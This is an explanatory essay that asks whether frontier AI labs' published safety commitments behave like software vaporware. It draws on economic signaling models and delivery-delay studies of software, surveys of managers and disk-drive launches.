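# Do frontier AI labs' safety commitments behave like product preannouncements?

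## What are product preannouncements and forward-looking safety commitments?

A product preannouncement is a firm's deliberate public statement about a product well before anyone can buy it. Technology firms make these statements routinely, and some of the products then arrive late or never. Since 2023, frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have made similar public statements about safety. They have said that they will finish a security project by a given date, set computing power aside for safety research, or stop developing a model that turns out to be too dangerous. Economists and marketing researchers have spent some forty years studying when product preannouncements are credible, how often the products arrive on time, and what firms lose when they don't. Whether their findings also apply to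 AI labs matters to anyone deciding how much to trust a lab's promise.

### Vaporware

Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, define a preannouncement as a formal, deliberate communication that comes "well in advance of the product's actual introduction". They measure delay as the time from the announcement to the actual launch, minus the time from the announcement to the promised launch. If a firm announces in January a product for July and ships it in October, the product took nine months instead of six, so the delay is three months. The delay is negative if the product comes early. It can't be calculated if the firm never named a date, so a product promised only "soon" can't be counted as late by this measure.

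Vaporware is an announced product that arrives long after its stated date or never. In 1986 Time's *Computers* used the word more loosely, for any product "marketed before it exists", which would include products that ship on schedule. The narrower definition doesn't depend on motive. Intentional vaporware is the term for cases where the firm knew the date was false when it announced it. A separate term is needed because outsiders can't tell from a late or missing product whether the firm knew.

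The word "vaporware" comes from the software industry of the early 1980s. In 1982 Ann Winblad, who ran a company called Open Systems Accounting Software, wanted to know whether Microsoft would keep developing Xenix, its version of Unix, because some of her company's products depended on it. Two Microsoft employees, John Ulett and Mark Ursino, told her that the work had stopped. She later recalled one of them saying, "Basically, it's vaporware." Winblad passed the word on to Esther Dyson, an influential computer analyst, who published it in her newsletter in November 1983 and defined it as "good ideas incompletely implemented".

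Xenix was an existing product with users, but Microsoft no longer intended to keep working on it, and the person who most needed to know was a partner who had built on top of it. "Vaporware" soon came to mean mainly a product that was announced and then failed to appear. The older sense is also relevant because several of the labs' safety promises are promises to keep doing something.

The standard example of the newer sense is Windows, which Microsoft announced in the fall of 1983. According to Time, Steve Ballmer, then a vice president, gave four release dates, starting with April 1984, and the company missed them all. In June 1985 Ballmer told the press that Windows would ship "before the snow falls", and it shipped that November. In a 2001 study of late software, Bayus, Jain and Rao put the original date at May 1984 rather than April, which gives the usual figure of eighteen months late.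 At the launch party, Stewart Alsop, the editor of the trade magazine *InfoWorld*, gave Bill Gates a Golden Vaporware award.

Windows did, however, meet the date Ballmer gave in June 1985, with a day to spare according to Time's reporter. A firm that can keep replacing its dates will eventually meet one, so a fair record of delay has to start from the first date the firm gave and note later ones as revisions.

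Windows was also a real project that proved harder than its makers expected. By contrast, a startup announced an office suite called Ovation in November 1983, advertised it heavily, and demonstrated it at trade shows, to favorable press coverage. Executives later admitted that there had never been a product and that they had faked the demonstration in the hope of raising the money to finish one. A customer waiting for both programs in early 1984 would have had little evidence to tell them apart.

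### Why firms announce early

Firms preannounce products largely for innocent reasons. A new operating system is of little use without programs that run on it, and the firms that write those programs need months of warning, so they start work before the system is on sale. If it is late, according to Wu and colleagues, they may have to stretch their budgets by six to eighteen months or drop projects altogether. Customers also want to know whether to buy now or wait, and investors want to know what the firm is working on. In its antitrust case in the mid-1990s, Microsoft called this kind of announcement "pre-disclosure" and said that, unlike vaporware, it was not meant to mislead.

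Preannouncements also affect competitors. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about a quarter of preannouncements responded to a competitor's announcement or launch. They also describe how IBM's early announcement of a disk-storage system flattened the sales of EMC, the market leader. One preannouncement tends to prompt others. In November 1982, VisiCorp promised to release Visi On, a graphical environment for personal computers, the following spring. Quarterdeck, a competitor, responded in April 1983 with a product due that November, Microsoft announced Windows in the fall, and Ovation followed soon after. By May 1984 only Visi On had shipped, well past its promised date and with two applications.

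Announcing a product early can also hurt the firm. Osborne Computer announced its next machine too soon, customers stopped buying the current one, and the lost revenue drove the firm into bankruptcy. Often, though, an announcement costs a firm almost nothing, so a bluffing firm can say the same thing as an honest one. Whether bluffing benefits the firm depends largely on the penalty for a false announcement, meaning all the harm the firm suffers when it fails to deliver, including fines, lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation.

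### Promises about safety

A forward-looking safety commitment is a lab's public statement that it will take, fund or maintain a safety measure in the future. Many of these commitments appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which labs set out which AI capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have published one since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also lists twelve companies in total, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

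Three of the twelve matter most for what follows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its approach to tracking and preparing for new AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, for instance in biology or cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for detecting when a model reaches a capability level that poses severe risk, and then putting safeguards in place.

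The labs have revised all of these texts. The RSP reached its ninth version in July 2026, and Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be "a living document". Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI published its first in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework again, but gave no date. That announcement is itself a small preannouncement, and without a date it can't be late. Products also change between announcement and launch, but a buyer can compare the finished product with what was announced. The text of a safety framework is both the announcement and part of the product, so judging a promise in it requires the wording in force on the day the lab made the promise.

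The commitments themselves come in four kinds, and they differ in what it would mean to be late.

A dated deliverable is a promise to produce a named thing by a named date. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the RSP has required since February 2026, Anthropic committed to develop and share a set of policy proposals for governments by July 1, 2026. Dated deliverables are the safety commitments most like product preannouncements, and their delays can be measured the same way, by comparing the promised date with the delivery date. This comparison doesn't measure quality, so a thin set of proposals published on June 30 would still count as on time.

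A resource pledge is a promise to devote a stated amount of money, staff or computing power to safety. In the best-known example, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Anthropic's plan to "resource and complete" a group of long-shot security projects doesn't state an amount, so nobody could show that the company had devoted too little to them. A percentage in a safety document isn't always a pledge. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, but this estimate describes current use, and OpenAI could reduce that use to 5% without breaking a promise.

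A conditional commitment is a promise to act, or to stop, if a stated condition is met. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs the time. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, says part of its appeal is that people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will come can still agree on what should happen if they do. OpenAI's original framework included such a rule. The company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below, so a "critical" score meant a halt. In its first RSP, Anthropic also promised to pause if safeguards were not ready, but it withdrew that promise in its 2026 rewrite.

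A commitment triggered by a model's capabilities has no fixed date, so it may not apply for years and then fall due within days. OpenAI had been publishing rules for the Critical level since December 2023, but its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity was GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The lab also runs most of the tests used to decide whether the condition has been met, which gives it more control over when the commitment falls due than a software firm has over when an announced release date arrives.

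A continuing practice, the kind of promise Ann Winblad was asking about, is a promise to keep doing something. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports assess the danger that a model might act on harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, but the promise still applies to each later model that qualifies. A lapse would be easy to miss because the only sign would be a missing report.

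Some of these statements are less binding than the word "commitment" suggests. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it will openly grade its own progress. In October 2024 it also posted what it called non-binding descriptions of safeguards it was still building, including the planned layers of filtering and monitoring, which is a clear case of a preannouncement. Non-binding statements still fit the comparison, because a press release about next year's software isn't a contract either, and people still plan around it.

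The labs' stated reasons for announcing plans early overlap with those of software firms, but they also suggest that a lab's own staff are among its most important audiences. Anthropic wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practice is heading and hopes other developers will copy its goals, much as a software firm tells partners what to build for. It also wants its roadmap to work as a "forcing function", a public goal set partly to make its own organization do the work, because many of the goals require cooperation between departments that don't report to each other. Karnofsky makes a related point about planning. A company that expects dangerous capabilities in a few years, and has promised to have safeguards by then, knows it has to start hiring now.

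### Setting the two side by side

Safety commitments differ most from product preannouncements in how easily outsiders notice a failure. People who planned to buy a program notice when it is late, and from 1985 Alsop published a monthly list of overdue products. Few people are waiting for a lab's internal monitoring system. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public roadmap and shows the full text only to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance. Labs have begun to let outsiders check their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which staff from four organizations, including METR, act as embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a lab with access to its models, records and staff.

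| | Product preannouncement | Safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A technology firm, through its executives or marketing staff | A frontier lab, in a safety framework, a roadmap or a blog post |
| Who listens | Customers, partners who build on the product, investors, rivals | Policymakers, customers, other labs, the lab's own employees |
| What counts as delivery | People can buy the product, and it does what the firm said it would | The named thing exists; the lab has spent the stated amount; it acted or stopped when the condition was met; the practice goes on |
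| Who notices failure | Anyone who tries to buy the product, and the trade press | Readers, if the lab promised to publish something; otherwise employees, the board and any outside evaluators whom the lab admits |

We can ask three questions about an entry in either column. The first is whether the promise is informative, meaning that a firm with no intention of following through would have been less likely to make it. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false, and a listener needs some further reason to believe it. The second question is whether the promise is kept on time. Answering it requires the original wording and date, and some care in distinguishing between a lab that is late, one that has quietly rewritten the promise, and one that never meant it. The third is whether the speaker loses anything by failing to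 keep the promise.

The answers to these questions can differ. The 1983 Windows announcement passes the first, at least loosely, because there was a real product behind it, but fails the second by eighteen months. On the third, it is hard to identify much harm to Microsoft itself beyond a joke award. According to Time in 1986, vaporware was hurting the whole industry by frightening investors and giving buyers one more reason to put off getting their first computer.

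## When does a false announcement pay, and when should anyone believe one?

A firm that loses little by missing a release date has little reason to name an honest one. Its customers and rivals know this and trust the date less, so the firm gains less by exaggerating. Economists study this with signaling models, which are simplified games in which a firm knows something its listeners don't, such as how soon it can finish a product. The firm makes an announcement, and the listeners decide what to do. Economists call the firm's private information its "type", so a firm may be a fast type or a slow type.

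The solution to such a game is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In a separating equilibrium, different types of firm say different things, so listeners can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types say the same thing and listeners learn nothing from it. An announcement that lets listeners tell types apart is called a signal, and it works because making it would hurt some types more than others.

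Listeners in these models are skeptical and judge probabilities correctly. A customer who hears that a product is six months away works out which kinds of firm would say so, and how often they would be lying. Real customers are probably easier to fool, so bluffing is probably harder in the models than in practice, yet it is still profitable in many of them.

### Announcing a date to keep a rival out

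Bayus, Jain and Rao's 2001 study, which also gathered delivery data on 123 products, models a dominant firm that is developing a new product while a rival considers entering the market. The firm announces a release date, the rival decides whether to enter, and the firm then ships on time or late. The rival will stay out if it expects strong competition soon, so the firm has a reason to announce an early date, but it faces a penalty if it ships late. The penalty is convex, meaning that it grows faster than the delay itself, and a parameter, β, scales it. A high β represents a market where the penalty for lateness is harsh.

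Suppose, for example, that the firm can announce a ship date of month 6, month 9 or month 18. A fast firm profits most by shipping in month 9 and a slow firm by shipping in month 18. Shipping earlier than that costs the fast firm 20 and the slow firm more than 100. Keeping the rival out is worth 100 to either firm, and the penalty is β times the square of the number of months late. The rival stays out if it thinks the firm is fast and enters if it thinks the firm is slow.

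The slow firm will never rush, because rushing costs more than the rival's absence is worth. It can only bluff. The penalties for each announcement are as follows:

| | Announces month 6 | Announces month 9 | Announces month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast firm, ships in month 9 | 9β | 0 | 0 |
| Slow firm, ships in month 18 | 144β | 81β | 0 |

The first case is a low penalty, with β at 0.5. A slow firm that says "6" ships twelve months late and incurs a penalty of 72, but it gains 100 if the rival stays away. It will therefore say "6", just as the fast firm does, and the rival can't learn anything from the date. The same holds for any β below 100/144, or about 0.69.

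Whether the bluff succeeds then depends on what the rival believed beforehand. If the rival thought most such firms were fast, it stays out. If it thought most were slow, it wouldn't give up a market because of a date that every firm announces, and the slow firm would pay 72 for nothing. The stable outcome in that case is a mixture in which slow firms bluff some of the time and the rival believes them some of the time. The date then gives the rival a little information, but only enough to leave it undecided about entering.

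If β rises to 1, saying "6" would cost the slow firm 144, more than it could gain, so it gives up that bluff. But it could still profit from saying "9", which would cost it 81. If the fast firm announces month 9, its true date, the rival therefore has no reason to believe it. So the fast firm says "6", ships in month 9 and pays a penalty of 9. Rushing would avoid the penalty but cost 20.

The fast firm knows its date is false, so its announcement is intentional vaporware, but it deceives nobody. The rival hears "6", infers that only a fast firm would profit from announcing that date, and expects the product in month 9. The slow firm announces month 18 and ships on time. Someone who judged the two firms by punctuality alone would trust the slow firm more, even though only the fast firm's announcement keeps the rival out. This pattern holds for any β between 100/144 and 100/81 (about 0.69 to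 1.23).

When β is above 1.23, the slow firm can't profit from announcing month 9 either. At a β of 1.5, that bluff would cost it 121.5. The fast firm can then truthfully announce that it will ship in month 9, be believed and pay no penalty, so the harsher penalty makes it better off. Within the middle range, however, a small increase in β raises the fast firm's penalty without making its announced date more accurate.

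These results depend on two features of the example. One is the convex penalty, which forgives short delays and punishes long ones. If the firm instead paid a flat amount for each month of delay, that amount would have to exceed 100/12, or about 8.3, to stop the slow firm from announcing month 6. A three-month delay would then cost the fast firm more than 25, so it would rather spend 20 on rushing and ship in month 6 as announced. We would therefore expect capable firms to be habitually a little late in markets where a delay of a quarter is mostly forgiven but a delay of a year is not.

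The other feature is the list of dates a firm can announce. If month 3 were also on the list, a slow firm that announced it would be fifteen months late and incur a penalty of 225β, enough to deter it whenever β was above 0.44. With β at 0.5, the fast firm could distinguish itself from the slow firm after all, by announcing month 3 and incurring a penalty of 18 for being six months late. So where penalties are weak, a capable firm may have to exaggerate more to be believed.

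The model's weak point is β. Bayus and colleagues assumed that false announcements are costly, but Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm object that the model doesn't explain where the cost comes from. The source matters because a court might fine any firm, but the loss of future customers affects only a firm that expects to have them.

### When the product may not exist

The rival in the Bayus model knows that a product is coming but not when. In Haan's (2003) *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, the rival doesn't know whether one is coming at all. An established firm sells the current version of a durable product, and only that firm knows whether it will have a new version to sell in the next period.

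A potential entrant will stay out if it expects the firm to release a new version, but customers will pay less for the current version if they expect a better one to replace it soon. A firm with nothing new would therefore like the entrant to believe a new version is coming and its customers to doubt it. A firm that does have one would like to hide it from its customers for a while longer.

According to Haan's *Supplemental Materials*, both audiences in the model draw their conclusions from how much of the current version the firm sells, not from a press release. Haan then proves by contradiction that no separating equilibrium exists.

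In such an equilibrium, a firm with a new version would sell the current one to half the market and earn 1/4 from it, in the model's units. A firm without a new version would have to choose a quantity that the first firm wouldn't want to copy, which would limit its profit to 5/16. But suppose it sold to slightly less than half the market. For the equilibrium to hold, both audiences would have to infer from that quantity that a new version was probably coming. The entrant would then stay out, and the firm would earn slightly more than 5/16. So it would always imitate the innovator, and the audiences couldn't tell the two apart.

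Only the pooling outcome remains. Choi and colleagues describe it as one in which every firm claims to have an innovation, so the claim conveys no information. This happens because Haan's game ends after the second period and a firm that turns out to have nothing new faces no penalty, as if β in the Bayus model were zero.

Bluffing leaves customers worse off even when the product is real. Suppose there is a one-half chance of a new version, and the price customers pay for the current version reflects those odds. If the new version then appears, their benefit in the first period is half of what it would have been had they known it was coming. Averaged over both kinds of firm and both periods, customers get about 6% less benefit than they would with full information.

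Haan nevertheless calls the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, because bluffing also makes research more attractive. A firm deciding whether to invest in a new version knows that if the research fails, it can still bluff for a while. For some research budgets, that makes the investment worthwhile, and customers may then get a product that nobody would otherwise have developed.

### When only reputation disciplines the firm

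Many people's first answer is that a firm that lies will lose its good reputation. In its antitrust case against IBM, the US Department of Justice accused the company of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. The economists Franklin Fisher, John McGowan and Joen Greenwood replied in their 1983 book on the case that true announcements help competition, and that deliberate lies were "highly improbable" because they would damage the firm's reputation.

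*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) tests how far reputation can do this job. Its model has no β, announcements are cheap talk, and customers can't sue over a broken one. A firm develops two products, one after the other, and each can be good or poor. Firms differ in ability, defined as the chance that any given product of theirs will be good. Before each launch, the firm learns whether its product is good and makes an announcement. Customers then decide whether to buy an existing alternative or wait.

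If there were only one product, customers would learn nothing from the announcement, because every firm wants customers to wait and so would claim to have a good product. The same is true of the last product in any series, since the firm has no later sales to protect. So in the two-product version, only the first announcement can carry information.

It does so because able firms have more to gain from being trusted later. The numbers in the following example are chosen to give round results. Firms' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The number of customers who wait rises in proportion to their confidence that the product is good, and full confidence brings in one more block of customers than no confidence. That block is worth 13 to a firm with a good product and 7 to a firm with a poor one. Firms value profit on the second product 90% as much as profit on the first.

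In equilibrium, firms with an ability above 50% tell the truth about a poor product, and firms below 50% lie about it. Out of every eight firms, four have a good product and say so, three have a poor product and claim it's good, and one has a poor product and admits it. Customers therefore know that four out of seven claims of a good product are true.

Suppose a firm's first product is poor. If the firm lies about it, it attracts four-sevenths of a block of customers, worth 4. But once the product comes out, customers see that it's poor and conclude that the firm is one of the less able ones. They put the chance that its next product will be good at two in nine. If the firm had admitted the problem, they would have put that chance at two in three, in this example the same chance they give a firm that promised a good product and delivered one.

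So a firm that lies loses four-ninths of a block of customers next time. For a firm with an ability of exactly 50%, an average block will be worth 10, or 9 after allowing for the delay, so it would lose 4 by lying and is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A firm with an ability of 80% would lose about 4.7, so it tells the truth, while one with an ability of 20% would lose only about 3.3, so it lies.

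No firm in this model is honest by nature. Customers lower their expectations after a lie because the firms that lie are those with poor prospects, not out of anger. An admission of failure is the only announcement they can take at face value, since a firm with a good product would never make it.

Reputation keeps more firms honest when future profit matters more. In this example, if profit on the next product counted for less than about 40% of profit on the current one, every firm would claim success and customers would learn nothing. If it counted for more than three times as much, every firm would tell the truth. Between these points, only the able firms are truthful. Fisher and colleagues were therefore partly right. Reputation restrains firms with a future worth protecting, but deliberate lies can still be common.

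Choi and colleagues also find that customers are better off on average when firms may make these announcements, even false ones, than if the government banned them. Customers discount what they hear, and they learn from both admissions and exposed lies. The firm may gain or lose.

An earlier paper, also called *Vaporware*, is less reassuring about reputation. Stephan Levy, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, considers two competing firms, one of which will release an upgrade in period 3, 4 or 5. Customers don't know which period. They will pay extra for that firm's current product in the period just before the upgrade, because they want to belong to the network of users that will soon dominate the market. A firm that can't release the upgrade until period 5 can collect the extra money sooner by promising it for period 3.

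When period 3 arrives without an upgrade, customers rule out the earliest date and revise their beliefs about the remaining two. Each further promise has less effect. In Levy's model, firms with early release dates tell the truth, while firms with later ones lie only if customers are likely to believe them. Levy describes a firm whose vaporware succeeds as "cashing in" on its reputation for truthful announcements.

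In both models a firm benefits from a good reputation, but Choi and colleagues emphasize its reason to preserve that reputation, while Levy emphasizes its opportunity to use it to mislead people. A history of kept promises is therefore some evidence that a firm will keep its next one, but weaker evidence if the firm has more than usual to gain from misleading people this time or doesn't expect to need their trust again.

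### True announcements that still do harm

Fisher and colleagues also argued that a truthful announcement can't harm competition. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner challenged this in their 1986 paper *Installed Base and Compatibility*, with a model in which all announcements are true and everyone believes them. Their result depends on network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each customer as more people use it.

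Suppose a firm truthfully announces a new technology that is incompatible with the current one. Some customers wait for it, which is the right choice for them. But when they buy it, owners of the old technology are left with a network that has stopped growing. Later customers who would have preferred the old technology may also find that the market has switched to the new one. The timing of even a truthful announcement can therefore decide which technology wins.

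Network effects also give firms more reason to exaggerate. In *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) consider two customers who arrive one after the other. The new product turns out to be only a little better than the old one, and each customer values the improvement less than being on the same network as the other customer. If the first customer buys the old product, the second will too, and the new product's maker sells nothing. If an announcement persuades the first customer to wait, the firm can sell to both.

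There is some evidence that such announcements affect buyers. In *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, Dranove and Gandal (2000) found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival and incompatible disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

### When an announcement encourages the rival

In the models so far, a rival that believes the announcement becomes less willing to compete. But an announcement also reveals that the firm has judged the market worth entering. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) studies this second effect. In its model, an established firm and a potential entrant each privately forecast demand for a new kind of product. The established firm chooses whether to announce that it will develop the product, and the entrant then decides how much to spend on developing its own.

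Ofek and Turut describe three strategies. With vaporware, the firm announces the product whether or not it intends to develop it. With "suddenware", it says nothing even if it is developing the product. With "trueware", it announces the product only if it intends to develop it.

Ofek and Turut's *Technical Appendix* (2012) shows that truthful announcements are hard to sustain here if rivals are the only audience, because one type of firm has a reason to mislead them. Suppose the entrant takes announcements at face value. After an announcement, it sees a promising market, works hard and has a 40% chance of success. After silence, it concludes that demand is probably weak, works less and has a 30% chance. A firm developing the product would then do better to keep quiet. If the chances were reversed because an announcement mainly frightened the entrant off, a firm with no plans for the product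 would announce it anyway to protect sales of its older products.

Customers who are willing to wait can make an announcement credible, even if the firm would face no penalty for lying. Suppose again that an announcement raises the entrant's chance from 30% to 40%, and that each percentage point costs the established firm 1, for a total of 10. Some customers will postpone a purchase if they are sure that the product is coming, and their business is worth 15 to a firm that ships it. A firm with a real product therefore gains 5 by announcing it. A firm without one would encourage the entrant and have nothing to sell to the customers who waited, so it stays silent.

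The established firm's best strategy depends on these customer benefits and on how well it forecasts demand. If it forecasts poorly, the entrant learns little about the market from its plans, and an announcement mostly works as a threat. The firm then chooses vaporware if the customer benefits are small. If it forecasts well, an announcement would give away valuable information, so the firm stays silent when the benefits are small and announces its plans truthfully when they are large.

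So an outsider can't be sure from a firm's announcement or silence whether it has real plans. The entrant may do better to wait and see whether the firm's plans leak out, even at the risk of entering late. Ofek and Turut also find that when the entrant doesn't know how good the established firm's forecasts are, the firm's choice to announce or stay silent never reveals this.

### What makes an announcement credible

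The models make different assumptions about who is listening and whether the firm will need their trust again.

| Model | Listeners | What only the firm knows | Later dealings | What the announcement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayus and colleagues | A potential entrant | How soon it can ship | None, but a penalty for lateness stands in for them | Nothing, or the firm's speed, depending on β |
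| Haan | A potential entrant and customers | Whether a new version exists | None that punish a bluff | Nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | Customers | Its ability and the quality of its product | A second product | Part of the truth about the first product, nothing about the last |
| Levy | Customers choosing between networks | When it can release an upgrade | New customers each period, who know which dates the firm has missed | The truth from early releasers; later ones may lie if customers trust them |
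| Ofek and Turut | A potential entrant and customers | Its forecast of demand and its plans | None needed | The truth if forecasts are good and customer benefits large |
| Farrell and Saloner | Customers | Nothing, once it has announced | None needed | The truth, by assumption |

Except for Farrell and Saloner, who assume honesty, these economists broadly agree that listeners can rely on an announcement only if making it would be less attractive to a firm for which it was false. A large penalty isn't enough if it falls equally on firms that meant what they said and firms that didn't. The reason a false announcement would be less attractive varies. A slow firm would be later than a fast one and face a larger penalty, a less able firm has less future profit to protect, and a firm with no product can't serve the customers who waited for it. In Haan's model, no such difference is strong enough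 to separate the two types of firm, so listeners learn nothing from the announcement.

When the penalty for a false announcement comes afterward, it also depends on someone finding out whether the firm delivered. In the reputation models, customers can revise their opinion of the firm only because they see the product's quality or notice that an upgrade hasn't appeared. A delay that nobody noticed would carry no penalty in the Bayus model either. Choi and colleagues concede that even customers may have trouble judging whether a firm delivered, because it can be hard to say precisely what the firm promised when the features don't yet exist.

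The economists disagree about whether a firm must expect to deal with the same listeners again for its announcements to be credible. In Choi and colleagues' model it must, and a firm's last announcement is always worthless. In Ofek and Turut's model, a firm can announce honestly even in a single encounter, provided that honesty brings in customers. Bayus and colleagues' model also needs only one encounter, but its penalty for lateness may well represent lost future business.

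They also differ on whether a believable announcement has to be accurate. For Choi and colleagues, false claims make announcements less informative. In the middle range of the Bayus model, the false date is informative and the true date would be useless. Whether a firm met its date is therefore a separate question from whether its announcement was worth listening to.

Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* (2017) that antitrust law, online discussion and a watchful press have made deliberate false announcements unprofitable in many industries, so firms can realistically choose only between telling the truth and saying nothing. That would put these industries in the range where β is high. But Mukherjee's model assumes this, setting the penalty for failing to deliver high enough to rule out bluffing and then studying what firms do. The actual penalty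 has to be measured, and it could differ between a phone that millions of people are waiting for and a product with few eager buyers.

Even a high β constrains only firms that name a date. A product promised "soon" can't be late, so the firm would face no penalty at any value of β. A slow firm could make that promise as easily as a fast one, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

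## How often do preannounced products arrive on time?

Between a quarter and two-thirds of preannounced products arrived on time in a handful of studies of software, hardware and crowdfunded gadgets, depending on the study and its method. Most of the others were a few months late, and a small share never arrived. Each study has gaps that could make firms look more or less punctual than they are.

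### The software record

Bayus, Jain and Rao tested their model of entry deterrence on 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995, taken from a trade newsletter's "Official Vapor List". The products shipped an average of 3.5 months after the promised date. Forty-seven percent were more than three months late, and six came early.

The six early products show that the list wasn't limited to overdue software. Still, an editor compiling a "vapor list" probably focused on products that looked likely to slip, which would make the industry look worse than it was. The sample also leaves out products that never shipped, because they have no delivery date, and this makes the industry look better.

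Bayus and colleagues also compared each product's delay with its lead time, the gap between the announcement and the promised date, and found almost no correlation (0.02). If firms forecast honestly and delays came from surprises, a product promised two years ahead should usually slip by more than one promised three months ahead, because there is more time for things to go wrong. Bayus and colleagues took the lack of correlation as a sign that firms were choosing some of their dates for strategic reasons.

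There are innocent explanations too. Firms may allow more slack on long projects, or most delays may come from bugs that appear in the last weeks of any project, long or short. Imprecise dates would also weaken a correlation.

Bluffing alone would not necessarily produce a correlation of zero either. In the Bayus model, slow firms that bluff name early dates and miss them badly, while honest slow firms name late dates and meet them. A market with many firms of both kinds would therefore show a negative correlation. A correlation near zero could mean that bluffs and honest mistakes roughly cancel out, or that neither has much to do with lead time.

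Bayus and colleagues also ran a regression on 82 of the products and found an inverted-U pattern in the delays, which they read as support for their model. The regression accounted for a tenth of the variation in delays (R² = 0.10). Strategy may well have influenced some of these dates, but this is weak evidence that it explains most of the lateness.

### What managers report

Wu and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,252 managers, mostly heads of marketing, at hardware, software and telecommunications businesses with at least 250 employees. They asked each about the most recent product the business had preannounced in the past two years. Of the 201 managers who replied, 82 had no preannouncement to describe and six left out necessary information, so the analysis covers 113 products.

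Eighty of these products, or 71%, were late. The late products were delayed by an average of 9.3 weeks and a maximum of 52. If the on-time products are counted as zero, the average delay falls to about 6.5 weeks, less than half the delay Bayus and colleagues found.

Part of the difference may come from asking managers about their own products. They may treat a revised date as the original one, and those with embarrassing delays have a reason not to answer the questionnaire. About five in six recipients did not answer it. But managers also know about one-week delays that an outsider would miss, which may help explain why such a large share of the products counted as late.

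Wu and colleagues asked what an outsider should look for when judging an announced date. They sorted the possible causes of delay into three groups: motivation (whether the firm wants to launch on time), opportunity (whether others would tolerate a delay), and ability (whether the firm can meet the date). The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a link to delay at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed.

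| Group | Factor | Delay | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The firm was responding to a competitor or trying to preempt one | Longer | 0.016 |
| Motivation | The new product would take sales from the firm's existing products | Longer | 0.035 |
| Opportunity | The firm dominates its market | Shorter | 0.084 |
| Opportunity | The firm's partners have the power to punish it | Shorter | 0.083 |
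| Ability | The product is highly innovative | Longer | 0.040 |
| Ability | The firm's departments coordinate well | Shorter | below 0.001 |
| Ability | Top managers insist on punctuality | Shorter | 0.016 |

The evidence for the two opportunity factors is only suggestive, because neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The measure of partner power is also crude, because it uses just two questions about how much the makers of complementary products depend on the firm.

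Competition can lead firms to preannounce products they don't deliver. When Airbus announced a double-decker jet with 555 seats, Boeing preannounced a stretched version of its 747. It then withdrew the plan in favor of a smaller, faster plane, and by 2004 that plane was on hold too. A competitive motive doesn't prove bad faith, though, because a firm in a hurry to answer a rival may announce a product that it has barely begun to design but fully intends to build.

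Lateness is most strongly linked to how well departments coordinate, which suggests that it has more to do with competence than with intent to mislead. Monarch Computer, for example, promised its textile customers a new knitting machine within six months. According to its director of software development, the people selling the machine hadn't considered that its software might be difficult to write.

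But the survey probably exaggerates this link, because the manager who reported the delay also rated the departments. Managers were asked whether departments "often blame each other when products fail", and a manager who has just been through a late launch is likely to remember more blame. The question about top managers' insistence on punctuality was also close to asking whether delays happen, because it covered whether top managers tolerate them.

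Outsiders can also rarely observe how well a firm's departments work together. They can more easily see whether an announcement follows a rival's, how novel the product is, and whether the firm dominates its market. Those factors are less strongly linked to delay in this survey, so even a careful observer would probably make many wrong predictions.

### Disk drives, including some that never shipped

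*The Strategic Determinants of Tardy Entry* (Berchicci, King and Tucci, 2008) avoids the problem of self-reporting by using an annual industry report that recorded when each maker of hard disk drives planned to ship a product and when it did. It covers 109 cases between 1976 and 1995 in which an existing manufacturer entered the market for a new size of disk, such as the 3.5-inch drives used in personal computers.

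A third of these 109 entries were at least a month late, and their average delay was ten months. The other two-thirds were on time, so the average delay across all the entries was 3.5 months, the same as for the software products. SyQuest, one of the late firms, scheduled its first shipments for mid-1982, ran into technical problems, and shipped in November 1983.

Berchicci and colleagues also found that eight of the 117 planned entries, or 7%, never resulted in a product. They left these out of their main analysis, along with the first products of startups, which may well have had a worse record than products from established manufacturers.

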